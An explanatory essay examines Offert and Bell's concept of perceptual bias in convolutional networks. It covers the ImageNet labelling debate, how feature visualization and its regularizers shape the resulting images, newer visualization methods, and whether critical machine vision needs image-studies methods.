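# Fabian Offert and Peter Bell on perceptual bias and critical machine vision

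## The claim that machine vision is biased in how it perceives

Machine vision is software that processes images, for example by classifying or searching them. Most current systems use neural networks, which learn from example pictures rather than following hand-written rules. When such a system fails, critics usually look for the cause in the examples, such as too few pictures of some groups of people or pictures with insulting labels. Researchers call this dataset bias. In *Perceptual bias and technical metapictures*, Offert and Bell (2020) argue that dataset bias is only part of the problem. In their view, a network also has its own way of representing the visual world, which differs from what people assume, and they call this discrepancy perceptual bias. Their evidence comes from feature visualization, a technique that produces pictures of what a chosen part of a network responds to.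 They conclude that criticism of machine vision needs the methods of image studies (in German, *Bildwissenschaft*) as well as those of computer science.

Fabian Offert teaches at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and works in digital humanities, which combines computing with the study of culture, according to *Asst. Prof. Dr. Fabian Offert*, a profile from the Bibliotheca Hertziana, an art-history institute in Rome. Peter Bell is an art historian who had previously worked on a computer-aided analysis of poses in religious images. The journal *AI & Society* published their paper online in 2020 and in print in 2021. In an earlier conference paper, *Critical Machine Vision*, Bell and Offert (2020) proposed using the tools of the humanities to study computer vision, but did not yet mention perceptual bias. Offert and Bell (2021) used the term in a second earlier paper, *Understanding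 Perceptual Bias in Machine Vision Systems*, written for a German informatics conference in autumn 2020.

### How a convolutional network learns

The paper deals with convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A picture enters a CNN as a grid of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer (a "neuron") multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the products, and in most networks replaces a negative result with zero:

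output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that the network also learns. In a convolutional layer, the weights form a small grid, called a filter or kernel, which slides across the picture and produces one number at each position. For example, a three-by-three filter with −1, −2, −1 in its left column, zeros in the middle and 1, 2, 1 on the right detects vertical edges. The products sum to zero over a uniform patch and to a large number over a boundary with dark on the left and light on the right. Engineers used to design such filters by hand, but a CNN learns its own. Because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, later layers can respond to combinations of edges, then to textures and parts of objects.

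During training, the network predicts the label of an image, and a loss function measures how far the prediction is from the correct label. Backpropagation then calculates how a slight change in each weight would change the loss L, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss: w ← w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. This process repeats many times over the whole training set. Engineers periodically test the network on images they have held back, because it can overfit, which means it gets the training labels right but fails on other images.

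The output of a late layer can serve as an embedding, a list of numbers that places an image in a space where related items lie close together. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, embeds images and texts in the same space, so a photograph of a cat lies near the words "a photo of a cat". Offert turns to models of this type in his later work.

### The quarrel over ImageNet

The paper entered a debate about ImageNet, a training set that researchers at Princeton and Stanford had introduced in 2009. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, searched the web for pictures of each one, and paid crowd workers to confirm the matches. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) reported in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that the full collection had 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, of which 2,832 were kinds of person. Most research used only the 1,000 categories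 of an annual competition, and only three of those were kinds of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen went through the rest in *Excavating AI*, an essay of September 2019. They described a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser" and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob". Some of the labels were slurs. Others, such as "debtor", were harmless words for things a photograph cannot show. Crawford and Paglen had also built ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied the person labels to portraits visitors uploaded. It went viral that month, and Ruiz (2019) reported in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* that it was giving people of colour racist labels.

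In the same weeks, the ImageNet team announced that it had judged 1,593 of the person categories unsafe and would delete their 600,040 images. Offert and Bell present this as a consequence of the outcry over "Excavating AI", which is too simple because the work began earlier. In the announcement, Yang and colleagues date the start of their project to September 2018 and say that they had blocked downloads of the full collection since January 2019, months before the website went viral. In March 2021, ImageNet (2021) reported the removal of 2,702 person categories. The 1,000 competition categories, on which the network in Offert and Bell's case study was trained, did not change.

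In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) surveyed 65 models from a large public library and found only one that used the cleaned version of ImageNet, although 20 of them dated from after its release. This supports Offert and Bell's distrust of quick repairs, though for a reason they do not give. The repair could not affect how the other 64 models represent images, because they did not use the cleaned version.

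Besides deleting bad categories, a developer can add more varied pictures. Offert and Bell cite IBM's Diversity in Faces, a set of almost a million Flickr photographs that IBM assembled to balance skin tone, age, gender and facial structure. They fear that such efforts increase trust in technical fixes that "fix (almost) nothing". Crawford and Paglen also criticize the dataset for its use of skull measurements in the name of fairness, and write that shifting demographics offers "no easy technical 'fix'". Their objection is political, because someone still decides which categories exist and what a picture means. Offert and Bell object instead that even if developers made every such decision justly and filled each category with a perfectly varied set of pictures, the network they trained could still represent those pictures in a way nobody foresaw.

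Offert and Bell overstate how new their idea is when they say that critical work looks "almost exclusively" at data. Yang and colleagues cite a large literature on fairer algorithms and warn that a poor algorithm can exploit even a good dataset. But those algorithms mostly adjust a model's results between social groups. Offert and Bell's complaint has more substance when it concerns the separate issue of how a network represents a face or a fence. The paper contains no experiment that holds the data fixed, varies the network and measures a social harm. Its demonstrations concern how far people can interpret these systems.

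### Perceptual topology and perceptual bias

The definitions rest on an older idea from machine learning, inductive bias, which is a prior assumption that a learning system uses to deal with data it has not seen. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, traces the idea to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in 1980 that a program without such assumptions could not generalize from its examples. The sliding filter of a CNN is an inductive bias because, even before training, it makes the network treat a pattern in the top left corner like the same pattern in the bottom right.

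Offert and Bell define a system's perceptual topology as the set of inductive biases that determine its capability to represent the visual world. They define perceptual bias as the difference between how we reasonably expect the system to represent that world and its actual perceptual topology. Unlike the topology, then, the bias depends on someone's expectations as well as on the machine. Offert and Bell call the difference "surprisingly large" in many common systems, but they propose no way to measure it.

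Offert and Bell's example is a network that tells cats from dogs. Suppose engineers collect a large set of labelled photographs, hold back a tenth of them, and train the network until its score on that tenth stops rising. It will probably reach about 99 per cent. The network clearly has something that functions as the concept "cat", but the score depends only on its answers, and many different internal arrangements would produce the same answers. One network might rely on the outline of the ears, another on the texture of the fur.

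The same example shows the difference between the two kinds of bias. There would be dataset bias if most of the cats sat on sofas and most of the dogs stood on lawns, because a network could then score well by detecting grass. Better photographs would fix that. But every unaltered photograph of a cat shows both outline and fur, so even a very varied collection may not determine which of the two the network should use. In that case, something in the network or its training must determine it. Offert and Bell, drawing on experiments by other researchers, hold that common CNNs favour texture.

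To explain why people find perceptual bias hard to grasp, Offert and Bell borrow a distinction from Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, who write on law and machine learning. A system is inscrutable when it is too complex for anyone to work out what it does by inspecting it, as with a CNN that has millions of connections. It is non-intuitive when the relationship behind its decisions makes no sense to people even after they have found it. A one-line rule that sorted cats from dogs by a faint periodic pattern in the pixels would be easy to inspect but still baffling. Perceptual bias is non-intuitive in this sense. Better tools for looking inside a network make it less inscrutable, but they may only show more clearly that it works in ways no one would have guessed.

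Offert and Bell restrict themselves to explaining networks after training. They set aside proposals to redesign a CNN so that its inductive biases come closer to human ones, as well as the field of representation learning, which tries to make networks learn better internal representations in the first place. They give three reasons:

- Companies have little incentive, marketing apart, to build resistance to bias into their models, so most detection and repair will happen afterwards.
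- Thousands of models with the topologies in question are already at work in the world, and people need to be able to criticize them.
- In machine vision, controlling inductive biases remained an open problem in 2020.

The point about models already in use is enough to justify the restriction, whatever engineers achieve later. The remark about open problems describes the state of research and could go out of date. Some of the work that Offert and Bell set aside had already shifted a CNN's preference from texture towards shape. Their restriction therefore defines the scope of their study and is no evidence that a network's perceptual topology cannot be corrected.

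### Whose expectations count

The definition refers to "our" reasonable expectations without specifying who "we" are, so the gap between those expectations and how the system works depends on the observer. An engineer who knows that CNNs lean on texture will expect a new cat classifier to do so, and the gap will be small. The gap may be wide for a museum curator who downloads the same classifier to sort a photographic archive. Oddly, teaching the curator about CNNs' reliance on texture could narrow the gap without changing the classifier.

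Johnson surveys two general philosophical accounts of bias. On the functional account, which Johnson and Louise Antony have developed, a bias is whatever settles a question that the evidence leaves open. For example, people see shaded objects as if they were lit from above, so a flat disc with a dark lower edge looks like a bump. Johnson also calls this a perceptual bias, in a sense unrelated to Offert and Bell's. Biases of this kind can be useful or harmful. On the norm-theoretic account, which Thomas Kelly defends, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm, and so is always a fault.

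Perceptual topology fits the functional account well because it is a set of assumptions that determines whether a network relies on outline or fur, and it implies no blame. Perceptual bias looks more like Kelly's notion, since it is a departure from something. But it departs from an expectation, which is not in itself a norm. A network that classified every cat correctly in an unexpected way would violate no norm of accuracy. If "bias" is a criticism here, it depends entirely on the expectation being reasonable, and Offert and Bell never explain what makes such an expectation reasonable.

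Some of the expectations placed on machine vision are probably unrealistic. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, does not discuss Offert and Bell, but criticizes a habit of thought that their argument invites. Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation", which means measuring animals or machines against an inflated picture of human ability. In one of Buckner's cases, networks confidently label nonsense images, which critics took as proof of an alien way of seeing. But when the psychologists Zhou and Firestone showed people such images and had them choose from a list of labels, they could guess the network's answer with high accuracy. In another case, researchers optimize an image to excite one unit of a network, and strange composite creatures appear. When other researchers did the same with a neuron in a live monkey's brain, the images were similarly strange.

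Neither result proves that networks and primates represent the world alike. Choosing from a short list is an easy task, and two strange pictures may be strange for different reasons. But Offert and Bell call the CNN's way of representing the world "deeply non-human", and an illegible picture cannot establish that if a monkey's neuron produces one too. Such pictures do refute the hope that a single unit, in a brain or a network, should stand for something we can recognize. Offert and Bell say much the same about CNNs, where they find concepts spread over many neurons, but they did not make the comparison with a brain.

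I think Offert and Bell's best reply would be to drop the contrast with human vision and argue that the expectation is reasonable because the user's task requires it. Someone who relies on a classifier, such as a curator, has to predict where it will fail, and does so by assuming that it responds to roughly what people respond to in a picture. If that assumption is wrong, the curator will trust the classifier in the wrong places, and the fact that the human visual cortex is also hard to interpret does not prevent this. Buckner leaves room for this reply, since he grants that there may be good reasons to demand more of deep learning systems than of people.

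Offert and Bell write that machine vision systems are "inherently" biased, but on this reading only the topology is inherent, and the bias varies with the user and the task. This reading also makes the claim testable, since one can ask a particular group of users to predict a model's answers and count how often they are wrong. Zhou and Firestone's experiment came close to this test, and on their images people were right far more often than a "surprisingly large" gap would suggest.

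## Why a readable picture of a network shows less of it

Offert and Bell drew their evidence from feature visualization, a method that Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 under the name activation maximization. They argue that people can read the resulting images only after researchers have altered them so heavily that the images no longer show how the network represents the visual world.

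### Changing the picture instead of the network

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the method to an experiment of the 1950s. The neuroscientists Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular angle. With an artificial network, a researcher can calculate a preferred image instead of hunting for one:

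1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Pass it through the trained network as far as the chosen neuron, and read off the neuron's activation, which is the number it outputs.
3. Use backpropagation to calculate how a slight change in each pixel would change that number.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Return to step 2 with the altered image, and stop after a set number of rounds or once the activation is high enough.

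Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. Most versions also subtract a penalty for images that look unnatural, so the program searches for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)]

Here x is any image, a(x) is the neuron's activation for it, and R(x) is a number that grows as the image departs from real pictures in some chosen respect. The constant λ, which is zero or more, sets the weight of this penalty. "Argmax over x" means the image that gives the bracketed expression its largest value, and x* stands for that image. Because the program changes the image in small steps, it may stop at one that no slight change improves, even if a very different image would score higher.

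### Noise and its removal

With λ at zero, the result is usually a dense high-frequency pattern, in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Nguyen and colleagues show one that an early CNN classifies as "bell pepper", although no person would recognize anything in it. Offert and Bell call this syntactic bias because it concerns the image's form rather than its content, and they connect it with CNNs' preference for texture. They suggest that the noise may well be the closest possible visualization of what the neuron has learned.

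Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, interpret the same noise as a kind of cheating, activating a neuron in a way that does not occur in real life. They trace part of it to layers that skip positions as the filter slides, or that merge neighbouring values. Backpropagation through these layers leaves a checkerboard pattern in the pixel changes. Offert and Bell could reply that the layers belong to the network's perceptual topology. But a network does not run backpropagation when it classifies a photograph, so some of the noise may come from the method used to make the picture. Olah and his co-authors admit they do not fully understand the patterns.

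Researchers suppress the noise by regularization, adding constraints to the search. One common constraint is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of four pixels with brightness 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. Suppose the first row gives an activation of 10 and the second an activation of 8. Without a penalty, the program returns the first row. With a penalty of λ times the total variation and λ = 2, the first row scores 10 − 6 = 4 and the second scores 8 − 2 = 6. The program now returns the second row, so the researcher doesn't see the striped pattern, even though the neuron responds more strongly to it.

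Two other techniques act on the image directly. Blurring it between rounds removes fine detail, and jitter shifts it by a random distance so that patterns that work only at exact pixel positions lose their advantage. Both make outlines and textures visible, though Olah and colleagues note that penalizing high frequencies also suppresses genuine edges. Offert and Bell argue more broadly that any such constraint "automatically" moves the image away from the network's actual perceptual topology.

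### Mixed images and the borrowed generator

Regularized images are often still hard to interpret. For example, one neuron that Olah and colleagues examined responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Offert and Bell see two reasons for such mixtures. A neuron that stands for a class has to respond to many views of the same thing, and its image may combine them, rather like a Cubist painting. A CNN also spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses those neurons for other concepts. People expect an object to hold together in space, but the network scatters its aspects, a mismatch that Offert and Bell call semantic bias. They think this scattering makes recognition possible.

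The usual remedy is a natural image prior, a constraint that keeps the result close to real pictures. It can come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to distinguish such images from real photographs. Training continues until the generator's images look realistic. In 2016 Nguyen and other researchers placed a generator in front of the network they wanted to study, and searched for the best input to the generator:

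z* = argmax over z of [a(G(z)) − λR(z)]

Here z is the list of numbers (4,096 in their version), G(z) is the image the generator produces from it, and R(z) penalizes unusual lists. Both networks stay fixed while the program adjusts z.

This method gives far more realistic images, but only ones that the generator, G, can produce. If a neuron responded most strongly to noise, the program would still return something like a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues hope that a good generator can show whatever a network has learned, recognizable or not. But they also report that its images lack variety and resemble the nine real photographs that activate the neuron most. Engineers support Offert and Bell on this point. Olah and colleagues also warn that a learned prior makes it unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

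### The settings of Offert and Bell's own images

Offert and Bell list the settings for their own images, so readers can count the interventions. They used InceptionV3, a CNN, and optimized images for its output neurons, each of which stands for one ImageNet category. They worked at three sizes, called octaves, each 1.5 times as wide as the last. The final size was 672 × 672 pixels, so the earlier ones must have been about 299 and 448 pixels wide. Each octave took 2,000 rounds, for a total of 6,000 per image.

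| Operation | When it happened | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel change that raises the activation | Every round | 6,000 |
| Slight shrinking of all pixel values | Every round | 6,000 |
| Total variation filter | Every 20 rounds | 300 |
| Random shift (jitter) of 32 pixels | Every octave | 3 |
| Enlargement by a factor of 1.5 | Between octaves | 2 |

Only the operation in the first row depends on the network. Apart from the constant shrinking, there were 305 interventions, about one every 20 rounds. The shrinking was weak. With Offert and Bell's step size of 0.4 and decay of 0.0001, it multiplied each pixel value by 0.99996 per round, which by itself would have left about 79 per cent of the original value after 6,000 rounds. The filter probably mattered more, because fine detail had only 20 rounds to build up before the next smoothing. But the count does not measure how far the images departed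 from what the network alone would have produced, since a single heavy blur could change an image more than 300 light filters would.

Offert and Bell made the images in their case study with regularization alone, without a generator. Their sharpest criticism, that a GAN limits the result to images the GAN can produce, therefore does not apply to these images.

### Legible and faithful

Offert and Bell conclude that the "representational capacity" of these images is inversely proportional to their legibility. The term is confusing because earlier in the paper they speak of "adding back" representational capacity when they mean making an image depict something. In the conclusion they must mean the capacity to represent the network, which would be clearer as "faithfulness". They measure neither faithfulness nor legibility. Their argument supports at most a tendency for one to fall as the other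 rises, not a strict inverse proportion in which doubling one halves the other.

Offert (2017) presents an earlier version of the idea in *"I know it when I see it"*, arguing that two technical steps already amount to interpretation of a network before any viewer interprets it: reducing a space with very many dimensions to the two or three that people can picture, and regularization. Offert calls the network's internal states "non-concepts" because they have no intuitive equivalent in the world and people can describe them only by what they are not.

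Offert's example is open_nsfw, Yahoo's classifier for detecting pornography. The researcher Gabriel Goh used the generator method to produce images that the classifier rated as most and least pornographic. The least pornographic ones showed hills, streams and other pleasant scenery. Goh inferred that Yahoo had used such landscapes as negative examples in training. In Offert's view, "not pornography" had no definition of its own until training turned it into a particular kind of picture. He recommends showing many images of an internal state rather than a single one.

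This example fits poorly with the later claim about legibility. Goh's images passed through a generator, the strongest constraint Offert and Bell discuss, yet Offert still treats them as informative about the classifier. They may be, but Yahoo had not released the training data, so outsiders could not check whether the landscapes reflected the classifier or the generator's training images.

If faithfulness means the highest possible activation, the trade-off follows from the formula, because the image that maximizes a(x) − λR(x) cannot produce a higher activation than the image that maximizes a(x) alone. However, Olah and colleagues also made images clearer without a penalty, by taking the steps in a different coordinate system, in which fine detail builds up more slowly. This leaves the maxima of a(x) where they were, although it may change which of them the program reaches.

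The highest activation is also a doubtful standard of faithfulness. In ordinary use, a network classifies photographs, and a neuron's response to noise may reveal little about how it does so. Olah and his co-authors arrange the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained images, which have little connection to real use, to real photographs, which can lead to false conclusions. If a neuron responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, for instance, the photograph alone does not show whether the bird or the branch matters. Offert and Bell describe only the danger of false conclusions, because they take the unconstrained end as their standard.

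### A test against real photographs

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes these images the same way it processes photographs. They used Inception-V1, an older relative of Offert and Bell's network, and made ten optimized images for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They then compared each layer's activations for these images with its activations for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

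The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A score near 0 meant that an optimized image of a cat resembled photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of an aeroplane would. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. To check whether the images scored low merely because they were unfamiliar to the network, the researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of things outside all the ImageNet categories. Two such photographs of the same kind of thing still resembled each other much more than the optimized images resembled photographs, except in the last few layers.

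This supports Offert and Bell's distrust of legible images, because the images tested were regularized. A picture with recognizable cat features can activate the "cat" output by a different route than a photograph does. But Geirhos and colleagues did not run the check on raw noise, so their results don't show that noise would have done better. They also warn that an image can pass the check and still mislead. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, a neuron that responds only to grass might yield a realistic picture of a cow in a field.

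Their theorem applies to noise as well. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a user has the image that produces 0 and the image that produces 1. Two neurons can share both images even though a particular photograph activates one at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. Someone who always guesses 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, without further knowledge of the neuron, no method of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error. This holds for neural networks in general and even for functions that only rise or only fall. The exceptions are very simple functions, such as a straight line with a single input.

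The theorem therefore undermines the assumption that the noise image represents the network faithfully. Regularization may move an image away from the neuron's true maximum, but even if the noise image is that maximum, it is only one possible image and doesn't determine how the neuron responds to the others.

The theorem concerns what can be guaranteed in the worst case, and in practice the images help somewhat. Geirhos and his co-authors cite an experiment in which people saw images optimized for a neuron and then tried to pick which of two photographs activated it strongly. They did better than chance, though real photographs that activated the neuron helped them more. Geirhos and his co-authors therefore recommend feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. They also showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate such images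 while leaving the network's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged.

### The method since 2025

Most recent work has added stronger constraints. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations inside the network are distributed much as they are for real reference photographs, rather than maximizing the activation. On ResNet50, a widely used CNN, the network assigned 99.9 per cent of the resulting class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4 per cent for MACO, a leading earlier method. Participants in a 58-person study also found the new images easier to understand.

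Here legibility and one kind of faithfulness increased together, so the trade-off between them is not strict. But the program had copied its internal statistics from photographs of the same class, so agreement with that class is weaker evidence than it looks. For the same reason, the program would probably do well on Geirhos and Zimmermann's check. Görgün and colleagues try to remove details irrelevant to the chosen neuron, such as a grass background, by weighting each activation by its relevance. They acknowledge that the field still lacks agreed measures of success.

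Another way to get clearer images is to visualize a better unit than the single neuron. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) applied feature visualization to the image generator Stable Diffusion. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Images for one of the layer's original channels mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers. Images for individual features were often clearer, showing human figures, roses or cables. One feature consistently produced diagonal strokes, and the pictures that activated it most shared a diagonal composition but no common object.

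These results support Offert and Bell's account of semantic bias, but they also show that a researcher can reduce the mixing without forcing a mixed neuron to look like a single object. In one case, a stronger constraint turned a muddy texture into cables, which also appeared in the pictures that activated the feature. This suggests that constraints don't always move an image further from the network. Szokalski and Modrzejewski still needed a prior, because every run in their comparison that started from random noise instead of a plausible image ended in noise. They tested one layer of one model and judged the images by eye because they too found no accepted measure of interpretability.

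Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, come closest to measuring the trade-off. Like Offert and Bell, they hold that faithfulness and interpretability often conflict, and they treat a regularizer as a hidden assumption about what images look like. Instead of a single best image, they draw several from a distribution q:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

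Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, and s(x) is the activation of the feature under study. They approximate p(x) with an image generator. When β is zero, the method produces generic natural images. As β rises, it gives more weight to images that activate the feature strongly.

Zhou and colleagues tested 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model, and adjusted each method to reach a similar activation. The average activation was 16.2 for their images and 16.5 for MACO's. Four people then rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. Zhou's images averaged 2.92 and MACO's 1.92. So legibility can differ widely at nearly the same activation, which an exact inverse relation would not allow. But high activation is only one sense of faithfulness, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model processes their images as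 it processes photographs. They concede that a preference for natural-looking images may hide unnatural patterns that are important to how the model works.

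## Reading the pictures with the methods of image studies

If a feature visualization does not directly show how a network represents the world, it is unclear what kind of picture it is. Offert and Bell take their answer from the image theorist W. J. T. Mitchell, who published *Picture Theory* in 1994.

### Pictures about pictures

Mitchell's term "metapicture" covers any picture that people use to reflect on the nature of pictures. One of his examples is Diego Velázquez's *Las Meninas* (1656), which shows the painter at work on a large canvas that we see only from the back. A young princess and her attendants stand nearby, and several of them look out at us. A mirror on the far wall reflects the king and queen, who seem to be standing where we are. The painting makes viewers ask who is looking at whom and what the hidden canvas shows. Offert (2023), in *On the Concept of History (in Foundation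 Models)*, notes that older computer vision software could count the people and find the dog, but could not have inferred this play on representation.

Mitchell also thought that a metapicture could serve as a "summary image" of a whole theory of knowledge. Offert and Bell see the same promise in feature visualization, where one image is supposed to sum up how a network sees. They call such images technical metapictures. They adapt the concept loosely, since Mitchell wrote about pictures and they are writing about seeing. In the Diffractions Collective interview *Latent Deep Space w/Fabian Offert*, Offert said he was no expert on Mitchell but liked the concept because it shows how complicated representation can become.

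The more useful part of the adaptation concerns interpretation. A metapicture needs a viewer to interpret it, and with a feature visualization, the researcher has already begun that work by choosing filters and priors. Offert and Bell therefore call these images illustrations of machine seeing, not traces of it in the way that a photograph is a trace of whatever stood in front of the camera.

This contrast is too sharp. Chávez Heras and Blanke (2020), in *On machine vision and photographic imagination*, discuss the philosopher Gregory Currie's account of traces. A footprint is a trace because a different shoe would have left a different print, whatever anyone believed about the shoe. By that test, a feature visualization is partly a trace, since the same program with the same settings would usually produce a different image from a different network. The image also depends on the settings,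 just as a photograph depends on the photographer's choice of lens, exposure and viewpoint. To find out how much of an image comes from the network, a researcher can change the network while keeping the settings fixed, or change the settings while keeping the network fixed.

### Nagel's argument

Offert and Bell also appeal to the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that someone could know all the objective facts about a bat's sonar and still not know what it is like to be a bat. They infer from his argument that there is an "irreconcilable difference" between the human and the machine perspective.

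But Nagel's argument is about conscious experience, and Offert and Bell give no reason to think that a CNN has any. If it has none, the facts about it can't leave any experience out. Their conclusion does not need the argument, because it rests on what filters and priors do to an image, which would be the same in a system without experience. Nagel's argument may even weaken their case. If no picture can convey the machine's perspective, illegible noise conveys it no better than a legible image, and they have no reason to prefer the noise.

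In his 2023 essay, Offert avoids the problem by asking whether a model's outputs follow a consistent pattern, which an outsider can check. He writes that his question is "exactly not" what it is like to be a model.

### People behind fences

Offert and Bell's case study uses technical metapictures to look for faults in ImageNet. They argue that photographs make an old problem of classification worse, because a collection of photographs has to cover every concept, as a list of words does, and also represent the endless variety of individual fences and sunglasses. Any picture can therefore introduce a skew. These skews can spread because developers often train a network on ImageNet first and then adapt it to other data.

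Offert and Bell generated images for the output neurons of several classes in InceptionV3 and selected by hand those that showed something unexpected about the dataset. The image for "fence" showed wire mesh and what looked like people confined behind it. They then went through the 1,300 photographs in the class and found a few such scenes. In *Towards Open Computer Vision Methods*, a conference abstract about the same experiment, they put the share at between 1 and 5 per cent (13 to 65 photographs), depending on what counts as "behind". They conclude that a picture of people behind a fence looks more fence-like to the classifier.

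Offert and Bell did not test this conclusion. They could have painted the people out of photographs of fences and recorded whether the score for "fence" fell. They could still be right even though few of the photographs show people, because a network learns whatever separates one class from the other 999. A pattern in 3 per cent of the fence photographs is a useful clue if it occurs in only 0.03 per cent of the rest. But the mesh is a far better clue, and people without mesh appear in many other classes. It is unclear whether a person raises the score when the mesh is already there.

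Offert and Bell also ran one of the photographs through Google's reverse image search. Although a person dominated the picture, Google returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing. They call a connection between Google's algorithm and ImageNet "unverifiable but likely". It is unverifiable, but there is little evidence that it is likely, because the photograph did contain a chain-link fence, which a search engine trained on entirely different pictures could have recognized. They also report in their abstract that a text search for "chain-link fencing" brought up no people behind fences, so there is no sign that Google had adopted the association between the fences and people.

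The image for "sunglass" mixed glasses with body parts and with landscapes mirrored in the lenses. Among the photographs in the class, Offert and Bell found many close-ups of lenses reflecting the surroundings or the photographer. They had at first mistaken the landscapes for deserts, and they report the error as an example of how much viewers bring to such an image. This is probably the study's most instructive result, because the visualization correctly showed reflections while the viewers supplied the desert, and the photographs were needed to tell the two apart.

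Offert and Bell do not say how many classes they looked at before choosing their examples, so readers can't tell how often the method finds a real skew and how often it suggests something misleading, such as a desert. Anyone could also have found both skews by scrolling through the photographs. The method would save time if a critic could use it to identify which of the 1,000 classes, with about 1.3 million photographs in all, deserved a closer look.

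Both findings concern which pictures a class contains, so they are cases of dataset bias, as Offert and Bell say. Perceptual bias matters here only as a reason to read the images with caution. An example in their abstract is closer to perceptual bias. They visualized a network trained on a small art-historical collection and found that it relied heavily on drapery to detect portraits, where they had expected it to rely on faces. As with the cat's outline and fur, most portraits contain both, so the preference may have come from the network. But the data could also be responsible. If the other pictures in the collection also showed faces, drapery would have been the better clue for any learner.

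### The habits of photographers

Offert and Bell attribute the close-ups of sunglasses to the taste of stock photo agencies and hobby photographers, but did not investigate who took the pictures. Chávez Heras and Blanke did so for another dataset, Visual Genome, which contains about 108,000 photographs from Flickr. They were studying a 2018 BBC television programme for which engineers had applied a captioning system trained on Visual Genome to the broadcaster's archive.

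Digital cameras usually store their settings in the image file. Chávez Heras and Blanke recovered usable settings for 68,085 of the photographs, about 66 per cent of those they looked up. Canon and Nikon made more than 64 per cent of the cameras. Half the photographs were taken at a focal length between 35 and 85 millimetres, which gives a fairly natural field of view, and three aperture settings accounted for 74 per cent of them. Chávez Heras and Blanke infer that the typical photographer was an enthusiast with a fairly expensive camera and some knowledge of how to use it. The photographs without usable settings may differ, since scanned prints, for example, carry no such data.

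Offert and Bell argue that critics who concentrate on labels overlook these conventions, and that varied subjects do not guarantee visual variety. To show that a network can learn such conventions, they trained a CNN to distinguish wide-angle from telephoto pictures, and it classified 83 per cent of test images correctly. They do not know which clues it used, but suspect blurred backgrounds or the green tones of outdoor scenes.

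On this view, ImageNet's pictures of sunglasses are skewed because people like to photograph reflections. This is still dataset bias in the broad sense, but adding more kinds of sunglasses or wearers would not remove it if the new pictures followed the same convention.

### Whether the humanities are needed

Offert and Bell conclude that critical machine vision is "an essentially humanist endeavor". One defense of this is that people trained in looking at images notice things that engineers miss. The work on photographic conventions partly supports this, because it started from the theory of photography and led to a measurement that earlier critics of datasets had not thought to make. But trained viewers also see things that are not there, as with the imagined desert. Offert and Bell did not compare art historians with engineers on the same images.

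A more ambitious defence is that understanding a vision system is a problem of interpretation. In *Critical Machine Learning Studies*, an interview about their research group, Offert and Raley reject the idea that the humanities approach machine learning from outside. They say the humanities have addressed the field's important questions for centuries, such as how a representation differs from the thing it represents. In feature visualization, for example, whoever chooses a regularizer has to decide what a recognizable image looks like, and cannot decide this by measuring the network. But this does not show that the humanities already have suitable methods. Radiologists and psychologists also interpret images, and they test their interpretations by experiment.

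Offert has come to share some of this doubt. In his 2023 essay, he complains that critical AI studies has had less impact than one would expect because it insists on traditional humanist frameworks that "simply do not suffice anymore". The complaint partly applies to his paper with Bell, which modified Mitchell's concept to fit a new object but used Nagel's argument unchanged.

Offert and Dhaliwal (2024), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, describe three bad habits in the field, their own work included:

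- Critics treat a single output as a verdict on a system that might answer differently the next time. Many pointed to the extra fingers in generated pictures of hands, and lost their argument when developers fixed the fault.
- They regard models as black boxes and theorize from inputs and outputs alone, although every model builds on earlier models and methods that they could study.
- They draw conclusions about a fixed algorithm from one interaction, when the company may have changed the product since, or may be showing different versions to different users.

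As a remedy, Offert and Dhaliwal propose more openness to the technical disciplines and a humanities form of benchmarking, which means closely reading the whole system, with its many dependencies, as a critic would read a literary text. They also want the field to discuss its methods without fear of numbers. They admit that they can only hint at these steps, and they give no worked example.

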